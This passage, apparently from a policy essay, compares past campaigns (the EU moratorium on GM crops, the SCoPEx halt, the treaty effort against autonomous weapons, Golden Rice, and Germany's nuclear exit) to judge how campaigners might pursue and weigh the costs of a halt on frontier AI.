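The testing campaigns had to persuade governments to stop something they were doing themselves. European opponents of GM crops had an easier target in one respect, because no company could sell a GM crop in the EU without permission. Under a law of 1990, permission took up to four steps:

1. The company applied to one country, which assessed the crop and passed the file to the others.
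2. If another country objected, a committee of all the governments voted. Approval needed 62 of 87 votes, with more votes for larger countries.
3. If the committee didn't approve, the question went to the governments' ministers, who needed the same 62 votes.
4. If the ministers failed to act within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to approve the crop itself.

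In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 votes, more than the 26 needed to keep supporters of an approval from reaching the required 62. Seven more governments said they would take a cautious approach to approvals. France's environment minister, Dominique Voynet, was a member of the Green Party.

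This was not a complete legal veto, because the fourth step allowed the Commission to wait three months and approve the crops anyway. It had done that in January 1997 with an insect-resistant corn, over the objections of most governments. Austria and Luxembourg banned the corn within weeks, using a *safeguard clause* that let a country provisionally restrict an approved crop if it had reason to think the crop was dangerous. In April 1997, 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM food. After that, officials in Brussels were reluctant to overrule governments again, and they left applications undecided.

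Sources date the halt differently. The World Trade Organization (WTO) counted from June 1999, when the five governments made their declaration, to August 2003, when it set up a panel to hear complaints about the halt. Some accounts end it in 2002, when stricter rules on releasing GM organisms took effect. The simplest measure is the gap between approvals, which ran from October 1998 to May 2004, about five and a half years.

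The moratorium was also partial. Crops that the EU had approved before October 1998 stayed legal, so European farmers kept feeding imported GM soy to their animals while British supermarkets were removing it from ready meals.

### After the halt

The five governments got their labeling and tracing rules, which applied from April 2004. The ministers deadlocked again over an imported GM sweet corn, but this time the Commission used the fourth step and approved it in May 2004.

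The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the WTO. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that the national safeguard bans it examined were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Approvals had resumed by then, so losing the case had little effect on the EU. The ruling also had little effect on the national bans. In 2005 the Commission had asked ministers to lift eight of them, and the ministers had voted by a large majority to keep them.

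A March 2015 law made such bans much easier to defend by letting countries forbid the growing of a GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions used it within months. The EU ended its halt on approvals in 2004 and has since approved dozens of GM crops for import. But it has approved only one new crop for planting, a starch potato that its maker withdrew after two years, so in practice the halt has continued on most European farms.

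Gene editing has reopened the argument over GM crops. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered with newer gene-editing methods count as GM. In December 2025 negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to exempt many of these plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The exemption excludes plants designed to tolerate weedkillers. It is due to apply two years after the law takes effect, so in 2026 the existing GM rules still cover gene-edited plants.

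### A small halt won early: SCoPEx

Harvard's SCoPEx team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people, and several Swedish environmental groups published a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They warned of "catastrophic consequences" from dimming the sun and of *moral hazard*, the danger that a possible technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. About five weeks later an advisory committee that Harvard had set up recommended postponing the flight. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

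Harrison treats the timing as strong evidence that the letter was decisive. By contrast, the British project SPICE was already on hold when campaigners published their open letter against it, and two of the project's engineers had a conflict of interest over a patent.

The campaigners needed to convince only one university, which gave up little by agreeing. But others kept working on the idea. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released a few grams of sulfur from balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. In 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology. When a university stops, the work can be left to companies that are less influenced by open letters.

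### Who could block AI?

In all of these cases, a few people could stop the activity, and at least some of them sympathized with the campaign or had their own reasons to agree. They could usually stop part of the activity without giving up all of it. AI campaigners would find these conditions only in some places.

| Level | Who can say no now | Allies in office | Partial halt they could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
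| US state | Governors, permit agencies, town councils | Several governors and many local officials | Pause on large data centers |
| National | Nobody, for training; Congress would have to create the power | Some legislators | Approval before the largest training runs or releases |
| US and China | Each government, for its own companies | None committed to a halt | Limits on a few uses or on the very largest runs |

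States come closest to the European model. A data center needs permits, so an official can stop one by not signing them, as New York's officials are now doing with the largest sites. But AI companies can go elsewhere. The Soviet military had two nuclear test sites and faced protests at both, whereas an American AI company can choose among 50 states and sell the resulting model in all of them. A state could instead forbid companies to sell newer models to its residents, which would be more like Austria's corn ban. But this would anger residents who use those models, and companies would argue that only Congress can regulate a national market.

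At the national level, the voting rules work against campaigners for an AI freeze. Deadlock stopped companies from selling GM crops in Europe because they needed approval, but American AI companies don't need permission to train a model, so deadlock lets them continue. Under the Senate's current rules, 41 senators can block most bills, including one that would impose a freeze.

This suggests that the most useful early win might be a law that makes the largest training runs illegal without a permit, even if permits are easy to get at first. A later government, or an agency frightened by an accident, could then stop those runs by refusing to issue permits. Companies would probably ask for a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved. Campaigners would have good reason to resist this, because the EU's law contained something similar and the Commission used it in 1997 and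 2004. A permit system also depends on who runs it, since an agency whose head wants American companies to win an AI race would approve almost everything.

Any deal between the United States and China would need both governments to agree. The two presidents could announce a halt without a treaty, as Eisenhower and Khrushchev effectively did in 1958, but either could end it just as quickly. A treaty would last longer but would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The site visits that Atwood and Winkie describe concern nuclear weapons, not data centers, but they would at least give the two governments some practice at opening sites to each other.

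### What a weak halt would look like

The closest AI equivalent of the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground nuclear tests, would be a ban on releasing more powerful models to the public that still let companies train them and use them internally. Both sides could accept it for the same reason Khrushchev accepted the treaty. Outsiders can easily see a public release, so little inspection would be needed. Some people at the AI companies are already discussing keeping their strongest models in-house.

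That would be a real gain for someone worried about deepfakes or cheating at school, as the end of fallout was for parents. But it could increase the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies would go on building stronger systems, perhaps using them to build the next ones, while the public saw only the same chatbots and lost interest. A limit on training would have the same defect if it were higher than anything the companies planned to do, because politicians could announce a halt that stopped nothing.

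If campaigners' only alternative is nothing, a weak halt may still be worth accepting, particularly if it brings inspectors or permits that a stronger one could use later. The 1963 treaty brought neither. Its preamble promised further talks on ending all tests, but the treaty set no deadline for agreement and no penalty for failing to reach it. An AI agreement could do better by lowering its training limit automatically on a fixed date unless both governments agreed to keep it. A deadlock between them would then tighten the halt, as a deadlock among Europe's ministers did in 1999.

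## Seeking a treaty: the campaign against killer robots

Deadlock has the opposite effect at the United Nations arms talks in Geneva. Any country can block a decision, and until one is made, every army may keep developing weapons that pick their own targets. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has sought a treaty there for 13 years. It is the only one of the earlier movements that concerns AI, and it needs the consent of some of the same governments as an AI freeze would.

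### A method borrowed from the landmine campaign

Many of the people who founded the campaign in October 2012 had worked to ban other weapons before. Human Rights Watch had helped start the International Campaign to Ban Landmines 20 years earlier. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with that campaign, helped found the new one. Others had worked on the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

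The landmine campaigners had started in Geneva too, with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons in separate protocols. In May 1996 the members agreed to limit landmines but not to ban them. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Diplomats finished the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 countries signed. In 2007 Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, and it took less than two years.

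The killer robots campaign copied most of the landmine method. Its coalition of organizations works closely with a few friendly governments, such as Austria's, and talks more about morality than about military balance. Richard Moyes, one of its coordinators, wanted leaders to draw "a moral and legal line" against machines killing people, according to Amnesty International UK. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The campaign has not yet taken the method's last step, writing a treaty without the great powers if they refuse to join.

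Such a treaty was worth having for landmines. The United States never signed, but it has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. Many of the people in danger lived in countries like Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, whose governments signed.

### Asking for a ban before there were victims

In the mid-1990s, campaigners often estimated that landmines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year. Survivors who had lost legs came to the negotiations, and in January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola. The killer robots campaign had no such survivors to bring to Geneva. It argued that governments should ban the weapons early, because armies rarely give up weapons they have come to rely on.

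The campaign had one encouraging precedent. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them in battle.

| Weapon | Where governments agreed the ban | Used in war first? | Did the US, Russia and China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW, by consensus | Not as far as anyone knows | All three |
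| Landmines, 1997 | Outside the CCW | For decades | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Outside the CCW | For decades | None |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | UN conference, by vote | In 1945 | None |

However, a blinding laser is one device with one use, and the Pentagon had decided it could do without it. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone, ship or gun, so an army would give up much more by renouncing it. In that respect, a ban on autonomous weapons is closer to a freeze on frontier AI than to the laser ban.

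### A film, open letters and a useful phrase

The campaign had no real victims to point to, so its allies portrayed fictional ones. In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed the short film *Slaughterbots* to delegates in Geneva. He had made it with the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the 2023 pause letter. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students. Millions of people watched it online. The defense analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film assumed governments would build no defenses.

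The effect of *Slaughterbots* on governments is hard to see. Only five wanted a ban at the first talks in 2014, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. The campaign counted 22 when the film came out and 28 a year later, so it gained about five supporters a year before the film and six in the year after it.

Letters from experts gave the campaign needed credibility, because diplomats could easily have dismissed killer robots as science fiction. In 2015, more than a thousand AI researchers signed one arguing that autonomous weapons would be cheap, easy to copy and likely to start an arms race. Letters did less to restrain the signers. Google DeepMind joined a 2018 pledge never to help build lethal autonomous weapons, but its parent company still dropped its own promise about weapons in 2025.

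The campaign also commissioned polls. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries around the end of 2020, 62 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. Most Americans and Russians were opposed, but neither government changed its position. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that Americans' opposition weakened when they read that other countries were developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. AI campaigners should expect support for a pause to weaken similarly when its opponents bring up China.

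The phrase *meaningful human control* probably helped the campaign more than the film, the letters or the polls. Article 36, a British group that Moyes helped run, introduced it in 2013. Governments that disagreed about definitions could use it to say what they wanted to keep, and its wording made it hard to oppose. American officials preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Pentagon policy. The expert report that all sides accepted in September 2026 combines the two, affirming that international law requires "human control and judgment".

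It is also easy to agree with the phrase and do nothing about it. A soldier who has three seconds to approve a target chosen by software is arguably in control. In 2018, China had announced support for banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would count. For example, a weapon qualified only if nobody could switch it off.

### One veto among 128 countries

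The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so in practice any member can block a decision. Diplomats began with informal meetings in 2014 and moved to a formal group of experts in 2017. By the end of 2021 the group had produced some general principles but no treaty text. A conference that December gave it ten more days of meetings, a result that Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called "shockingly short" of what was needed.

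Countries can also stall by arguing about procedure. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes delegations refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers.

In 2023 the members asked the experts to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft after each session. Brazil announced in September 2025 that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from that draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 such countries.

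Campaigners meanwhile took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto, though its resolutions are not binding.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

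The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from the official records of the UN General Assembly's resolutions from those years, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 vote and lists China among the abstentions. In 2026 the resolution got 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

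The majority hardly changed after 2024, but the United States switched sides after Donald Trump returned to office, which matters more for a treaty on military AI than gaining a dozen other votes would.

The large vote totals were also for a weak text. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", which Stop Killer Robots itself called a modest approach in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support shrinks as the commitment gets firmer. About 164 countries will vote for more work, 130 say they want a binding treaty, and 76 were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. About a dozen backed a proposal that set a one-year deadline.

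### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts' mandate ended in September 2026 with a report that Russia and the United States had weakened. According to Human Rights Watch, the two countries got references to ethics, predictability and traceability removed, along with every mention of the weapons' design and development.

A CCW conference that opened on November 16 was to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates spent the whole week in informal session.

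Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The majority first gave up the word "protocol". Under the draft as it stood at about two on Saturday morning, governments would still have to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegates, who reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, objected to both terms, and both were removed by 3:30.

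On November 21, the conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Governments have agreed to start drafting rules, but they have not agreed on whether the rules will be binding, and each can still veto the result.

Russia did most of the visible blocking. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and Løvold describes both American and Russian delegates weakening the draft during the week. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they react faster than people, make fewer errors and keep soldiers out of danger, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains.

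The majority had another way to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, 65 members can call a negotiating conference without consensus, and 70 of the 76 countries ready to negotiate are members. But Article 8 also requires governments to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could reclaim its veto when the protocol came up for adoption.

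Taking a treaty to the General Assembly is a simpler way to avoid the need for consensus, because the Assembly can adopt it by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later.

### What the wars since 2022 have changed

Ukrainian and Russian troops jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can steer itself through the last few hundred meters still hits its target. Human control is therefore a weakness in this war, and both armies have good reason to remove it.

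The International Committee of the Red Cross now calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but it is less clear how common they are. Activists themselves say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but that no army has introduced them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

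The campaign can now point to wars, but it still has trouble identifying victims of autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites UN reports that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, in one weekend. But most such drones probably have human pilots, so a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover them. A missing leg was plain evidence of a landmine, but after a drone strike, only the army that launched it may know whether a person or a program chose the target. The dispute over the Minab school strike shows how long that question can stay unsettled.

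War has also made some governments less willing to give up weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, have left the landmine treaty since Russia invaded Ukraine. Poland also abstained in the General Assembly's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons.

### Thirteen years of progress or of delay?

Some people involved see the November decision as the product of patient work. On this view, the campaign built a *norm*, a shared expectation about how governments should behave, and drafting can now start from agreed language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while admitting that it could also be seen as falling short. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws found it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new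 rules within two years* (2026). The number of supporters has risen from five to 130, but this overstates the growth, because the five wanted a ban and many of the 130 want regulation.

Others see only delay. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had agreed to keep talking for a 14th year "while these weapons enable atrocities". Løvold concludes that countries serious about rules must now write them elsewhere. The campaigners' own record partly supports this view. In 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* reported "new hope" for negotiations in 2022. Landmine campaigners, by comparison, had their treaty five years after they started.

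The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether words will eventually restrain armies. So far there is little sign that they will. The campaign has changed what governments say about autonomous weapons far more than what they build. No major military seems to have given up a weapon because of it, and the Pentagon wrote its policy on human judgment in the month after the campaign formed, too early for the campaign to have influenced it much. The next two years are a fair test of the patient approach, which a binding text in 2028 would vindicate and another extension would make very hard to defend.

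### A treaty without the countries that build frontier AI

If the norm-builders are right, AI campaigners should circulate a draft treaty now, with a phrase as widely acceptable as "meaningful human control", and expect to wait more than a decade. Few of those who want a freeze think they have that long. If the critics are right, campaigners should avoid any forum that works by consensus and not read too much into lists of supportive governments. The deletion of "design and development" makes a freeze look less likely in either case, because governments that object to rules about how engineers develop a weapon are unlikely to accept a treaty that is entirely about development.

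The landmine method also depends on a treaty being useful without the major powers. Each country that stopped laying mines made some people safer, whatever the United States or Russia did. But American and Chinese companies train nearly all the most capable AI models, so a treaty that neither country joined would stop almost no training. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer match. It had 74 members by October 2025, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

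A few smaller countries have leverage because American and Chinese companies depend on them for parts of the chip supply. The Netherlands, which chaired the Geneva experts, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A Dutch ban on exporting these machines would do more to slow AI training than a hundred countries without a frontier lab signing a treaty. It would also cut one of the country's most valuable companies off from its customers, probably against the wishes of the United States, which the Netherlands relies on for defense.

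## Counting what a successful campaign costs: GM crops and nuclear power

A Dutch ban on exporting chip-making machines would mostly hurt ASML and its shareholders. Some earlier campaigns hurt people less able to bear it, such as children short of vitamin A or people living near coal plants. Critics of AI activism often bring up GM crops and nuclear power for this reason. They argue that campaigners exaggerated a danger and that their success did more harm than the technology would have. Harrison studied whether protests worked and deliberately did not address whether they should have succeeded, so the estimates of influence don't answer this criticism.

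### Is GM food safe?

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Because the European campaign had succeeded, the committee could compare disease rates in western Europe, where people had eaten very little GM food, with those in North America, where people had eaten it since the mid-1990s. It found no pattern in cancer, diabetes, allergies or other diseases that GM food would explain. A small effect might not show up in a comparison of whole continents, but the disasters that some campaigners had predicted would.

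The committee also found little evidence that GM crops had caused environmental or farming problems, according to *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*. That summary omits a problem the committee considered major in some places. Farmers who relied on one weedkiller year after year ended up with weeds it could no longer kill.

Evidence since 2016 supports the same conclusion. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health, told a 2026 seminar for Philippine judges that a further decade of data had confirmed no harm to health. ISAAA promotes biotech crops and ran the seminar with an industry association, so it is not a neutral source, but no major science academy has concluded the opposite. The consensus covers approved crops that people have eaten for years, not every crop that someone might engineer.

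### What GM crops do for farmers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, corn and cotton. On average, the GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The results differed greatly between crops that resist insects and crops that tolerate weedkiller.

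| | Insect-resistant | Weedkiller-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | +2%, could be chance |
| Farmers' profit | +69% | +64%, could be chance |

Industry funding made no significant difference to the yield results. Studies in academic journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies, which could mean that journals are more likely to publish striking results or that the other studies were of lower quality. Farmers who choose GM seed may already be better farmers, and not every study corrects for that.

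The soybeans that started the European campaign are in the group with smaller gains. Yield gains were also 14 percentage points lower in rich countries than in developing ones, where insects do more damage. Refusing GM crops therefore probably cost European farmers fairly little, and the larger losses were in poorer countries. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that farmers who used the technology gained $384.9 billion in total, 52 percent of it in developing countries. Brookes works for a consultancy, and the figure doesn't measure how much farmers who didn't use the technology lost.

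### Zambia's refusal

In 2002 a drought left more than two million Zambians short of food. The United States offered corn, some of it GM corn that Americans had been eating for about six years. President Levy Mwanawasa called it "poison" and refused it. He kept the ban that October, after Zambian scientists toured South Africa, Europe and the United States and advised caution.

Zambian officials also worried that farmers would plant the grain and that Europe would then stop buying Zambian crops. Zimbabwe and Mozambique had similar worries but accepted the corn once it was milled, because flour can't be planted. Zambia refused even the flour. The Zambian government made that decision itself, but European campaigners had helped turn the market it feared losing against GM crops.

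Aid agencies found other food, and no mass famine followed. No reliable count exists of deaths from the refusal, and the large figures some people quote are guesses. Refusing the corn was still a terrible risk to take with hungry people, given how little evidence there was that it was harmful.

### Golden Rice

The current version of Golden Rice contains added genes from corn and a soil microbe that make it produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind or die of ordinary infections.

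The best-known estimate of what opposition to the rice cost comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Even on a pessimistic forecast of the rice's impact, they calculated that introducing it in India in 2002 would eventually have saved 5.57 million of these years. They discounted future years by 3 percent annually, so a ten-year delay loses about a quarter of the total:

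5.57 million × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.42 million

This is a count of healthy years, not of deaths. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, used it against opponents of the rice.

The calculation depends on the rice being ready in 2002, and it almost certainly wasn't. In 1999 the inventors had only a prototype with little beta carotene, and a much better version came in 2005. In Philippine field trials in 2012 and 2013, the leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice, so breeders switched to another. Indian researchers who bred the abandoned candidate into a popular local variety got stunted plants with pale leaves.

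Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation caused much of the breeding trouble. Regulators approve each insertion of a gene separately, which makes it very expensive to develop several at once. Breeders therefore had to choose one and start again when it failed. This is a good point, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date. Better rules might have saved some years, but nobody has shown that they would have saved ten.

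The estimate also doesn't establish who caused the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman reasoned that, since the rice was worth $2.76 billion to India after costs, a government that waited must have feared some hidden cost. A government that expected more information in about ten years, with an even chance that its fears were wrong, would wait only if that cost was at least $1.7 billion, or 61 percent of the benefit. They call this minimum cost the opposition's economic power, but the label is wrong if the government was waiting for plants that grew properly.

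### The Philippine ruling

The argument about delay became much stronger after July 2021, when the Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers to grow. Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the rice's developers, report in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* that farmers grew it on 117 hectares in the 2023 wet season and harvested an average of 3.2 tons per hectare. The rice could supply at least 30 percent of a young child's average vitamin A requirement, and about two million Filipino children under five are deficient in the vitamin. The pilot did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

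Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, took the government to court. On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (Kershen, 2025), written by a law professor who openly supports the technology, quotes an amended ruling from that August. In it, the court said there was no evidence that GM crops "do not pose greater risks" than conventional ones. The court also found that regulators had no system for monitoring the crops after release.

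The government could fix the monitoring, but the original decision also relied on a lack of "full scientific certainty", which research cannot provide for any food.

Kershen understood in May 2025 that the ruling was on hold during an appeal to the Supreme Court. But according to an American government report cited that December in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the ruling was still in force and projects to distribute the rice had stopped.

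The immediate loss was small. The 2023 wet-season harvest would have been about 240 tons of milled rice, enough to give about 7,000 children 100 grams a day for a year. The total loss depends on how fast farmers would have expanded planting, and it grows each year the case continues.

### Objections that safety studies don't answer

Many opponents of GM crops had reasons other than safety. They didn't want a few companies to own the seed supply, or they wanted to choose what they ate. PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* objects to "profit-driven" technologies. In June 2026 MASIPAG criticized a newly approved rice with extra iron and zinc, partly as a threat to farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). A study of rats can't settle these objections,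 and people are entitled to refuse a product even if it is safe.

The complaint about corporate control fits Monsanto's soybeans much better than Golden Rice. Zagado and colleagues say the inventors donated the rice so that poor farmers can save the seed and pay no more for it than for ordinary rice. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that the project was an industry ploy to open the way for other GM crops. Even if it was, blocking Golden Rice for that reason means children with too little vitamin A suffer because of a dispute about seed companies.

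### Closing reactors in Germany

Germany's nuclear exit has a better estimate, because researchers could observe what happened to the power supply afterward. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, compared the electricity system after the 2011 closures with a model of the same system with the reactors still running. They worked in three steps:

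1. They used hourly records and machine learning to predict how much each power plant would have run without the closures.
2. They compared this with what the plants actually did. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the missing electricity.
3. They estimated how many people the extra air pollution killed, and put a money value on those deaths and the other costs.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year, which accounted for over 70 percent of the cost, or roughly $7.6 million per death. The published version (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

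German renewable output grew by more than nuclear output fell between 2010 and 2017, and defenders of the exit say that renewables, not coal, replaced the reactors. But if the wind and solar farms would have been built anyway, they could have replaced coal instead. The defenders' better argument is that closing reactors sustained political support for renewables, so fewer would have been built without the exit. The model can't test this. Economists also disagree about how to value the death of an elderly person with lung disease, which affects the euro total but not the number of deaths.

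The benefit of Germany's nuclear exit was a lower risk of an accident. By 2011 the world had seen two very large accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 14,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had one accident every 700 years. If each accident cost €170 billion, about as much as Fukushima, the closures saved around €240 million a year on average. To justify even the lowest estimate of the exit's cost, €3 billion a year, a German accident would have to cost about 12 times as much as Fukushima or be about 12 times as likely as the historical rate implies.

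The campaigners bear only part of the responsibility for this. Harrison estimates protest's influence on the exit at 10 to 30 percentage points, so their share of the 1,100 deaths would be 110 to 330 a year. The government could also have closed its coal plants first, and most anti-nuclear campaigners would have been glad if it had.

### How a campaign can check itself

Campaigners on GM food and nuclear power rarely said in advance what would change their minds. A campaign could do so in four steps:

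1. **Write down what would show the claim false, and by when.** In 1999 an opponent of GM food could have promised to drop the health argument if North Americans were no sicker than Europeans after 15 years.
2. **Count what people lose while the halt lasts.** The count should include people abroad, start from critics' figures and say what will replace the missing product.
3. **Keep safety separate from other objections.** Someone who opposes corporate control should say so, and not call the food poisonous because that works better.
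4. **Choose a limit that people can undo, with a condition for lifting it that someone could meet.** A missing monitoring system is such a condition, and a lack of full certainty isn't.

A limit can be easier to undo on paper than in practice. Europe resumed GM approvals in 2004, but its farmers still plant hardly any GM crops. Germany has been dismantling its reactors, so a new government could not simply switch them back on. But limits that are easy to undo are also easy to abandon for bad reasons, as happened when the nuclear powers ended their halt on weapons testing in 1961.

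### Does the GM record discredit AI campaigners?

Critics argue that AI campaigners are repeating the GM campaign. Like GM campaigners, they warn of an invisible catastrophe, use frightening demonstrations and want companies to prove that nothing will go wrong. On this view, anyone who trusted the experts on GM food should be just as skeptical of activists who want to stop AI.

The usual reply is that AI experts are divided. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Expert opinion on AI looks very different. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something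 similarly permanent and severe. With slightly different wording, the median was 10 percent.

These numbers are uncertain because only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, their answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey also predates the models that alarmed lab employees in 2026. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and Pew found in 2024 that AI experts were much more optimistic than the American public about AI's effects on the country. So the gap between experts and the public on AI in general resembles the one over GM food, but the comparison fails on the chance of a catastrophe.

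Fear of AI is hard to dismiss as ignorance because many of the people who worry about the technology also build it. The heads and senior researchers of several AI companies have signed letters warning about AI, whereas Monsanto's scientists did not sign letters warning that their soybeans might get out of control.

But developers can be wrong too. The biologists who paused some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 feared accidents that never happened. Their mistake did very little harm because the pause was short and narrow.

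### What an AI halt could cost

The greatest harm from an AI halt might be a delay in new medicines. The length of the delay would depend on what the halt covers. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing. Training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of that amount. A freeze on only the largest training runs would still allow tools like that, much as opponents of GM food left GM insulin alone. But general models are increasingly useful in research too, and an exemption for small models would not cover the next generation of those. New drugs need years of trials, so a year's halt in training would not delay every medicine by a year.

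Suppose a one-year halt cost a million lives through delayed treatments. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so, counting only them, the halt would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

1 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.012 percentage points

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would only need to believe that the halt removed about a four-hundredth of that risk. This is why campaigners who fear extinction find arguments about delayed medicines unpersuasive.

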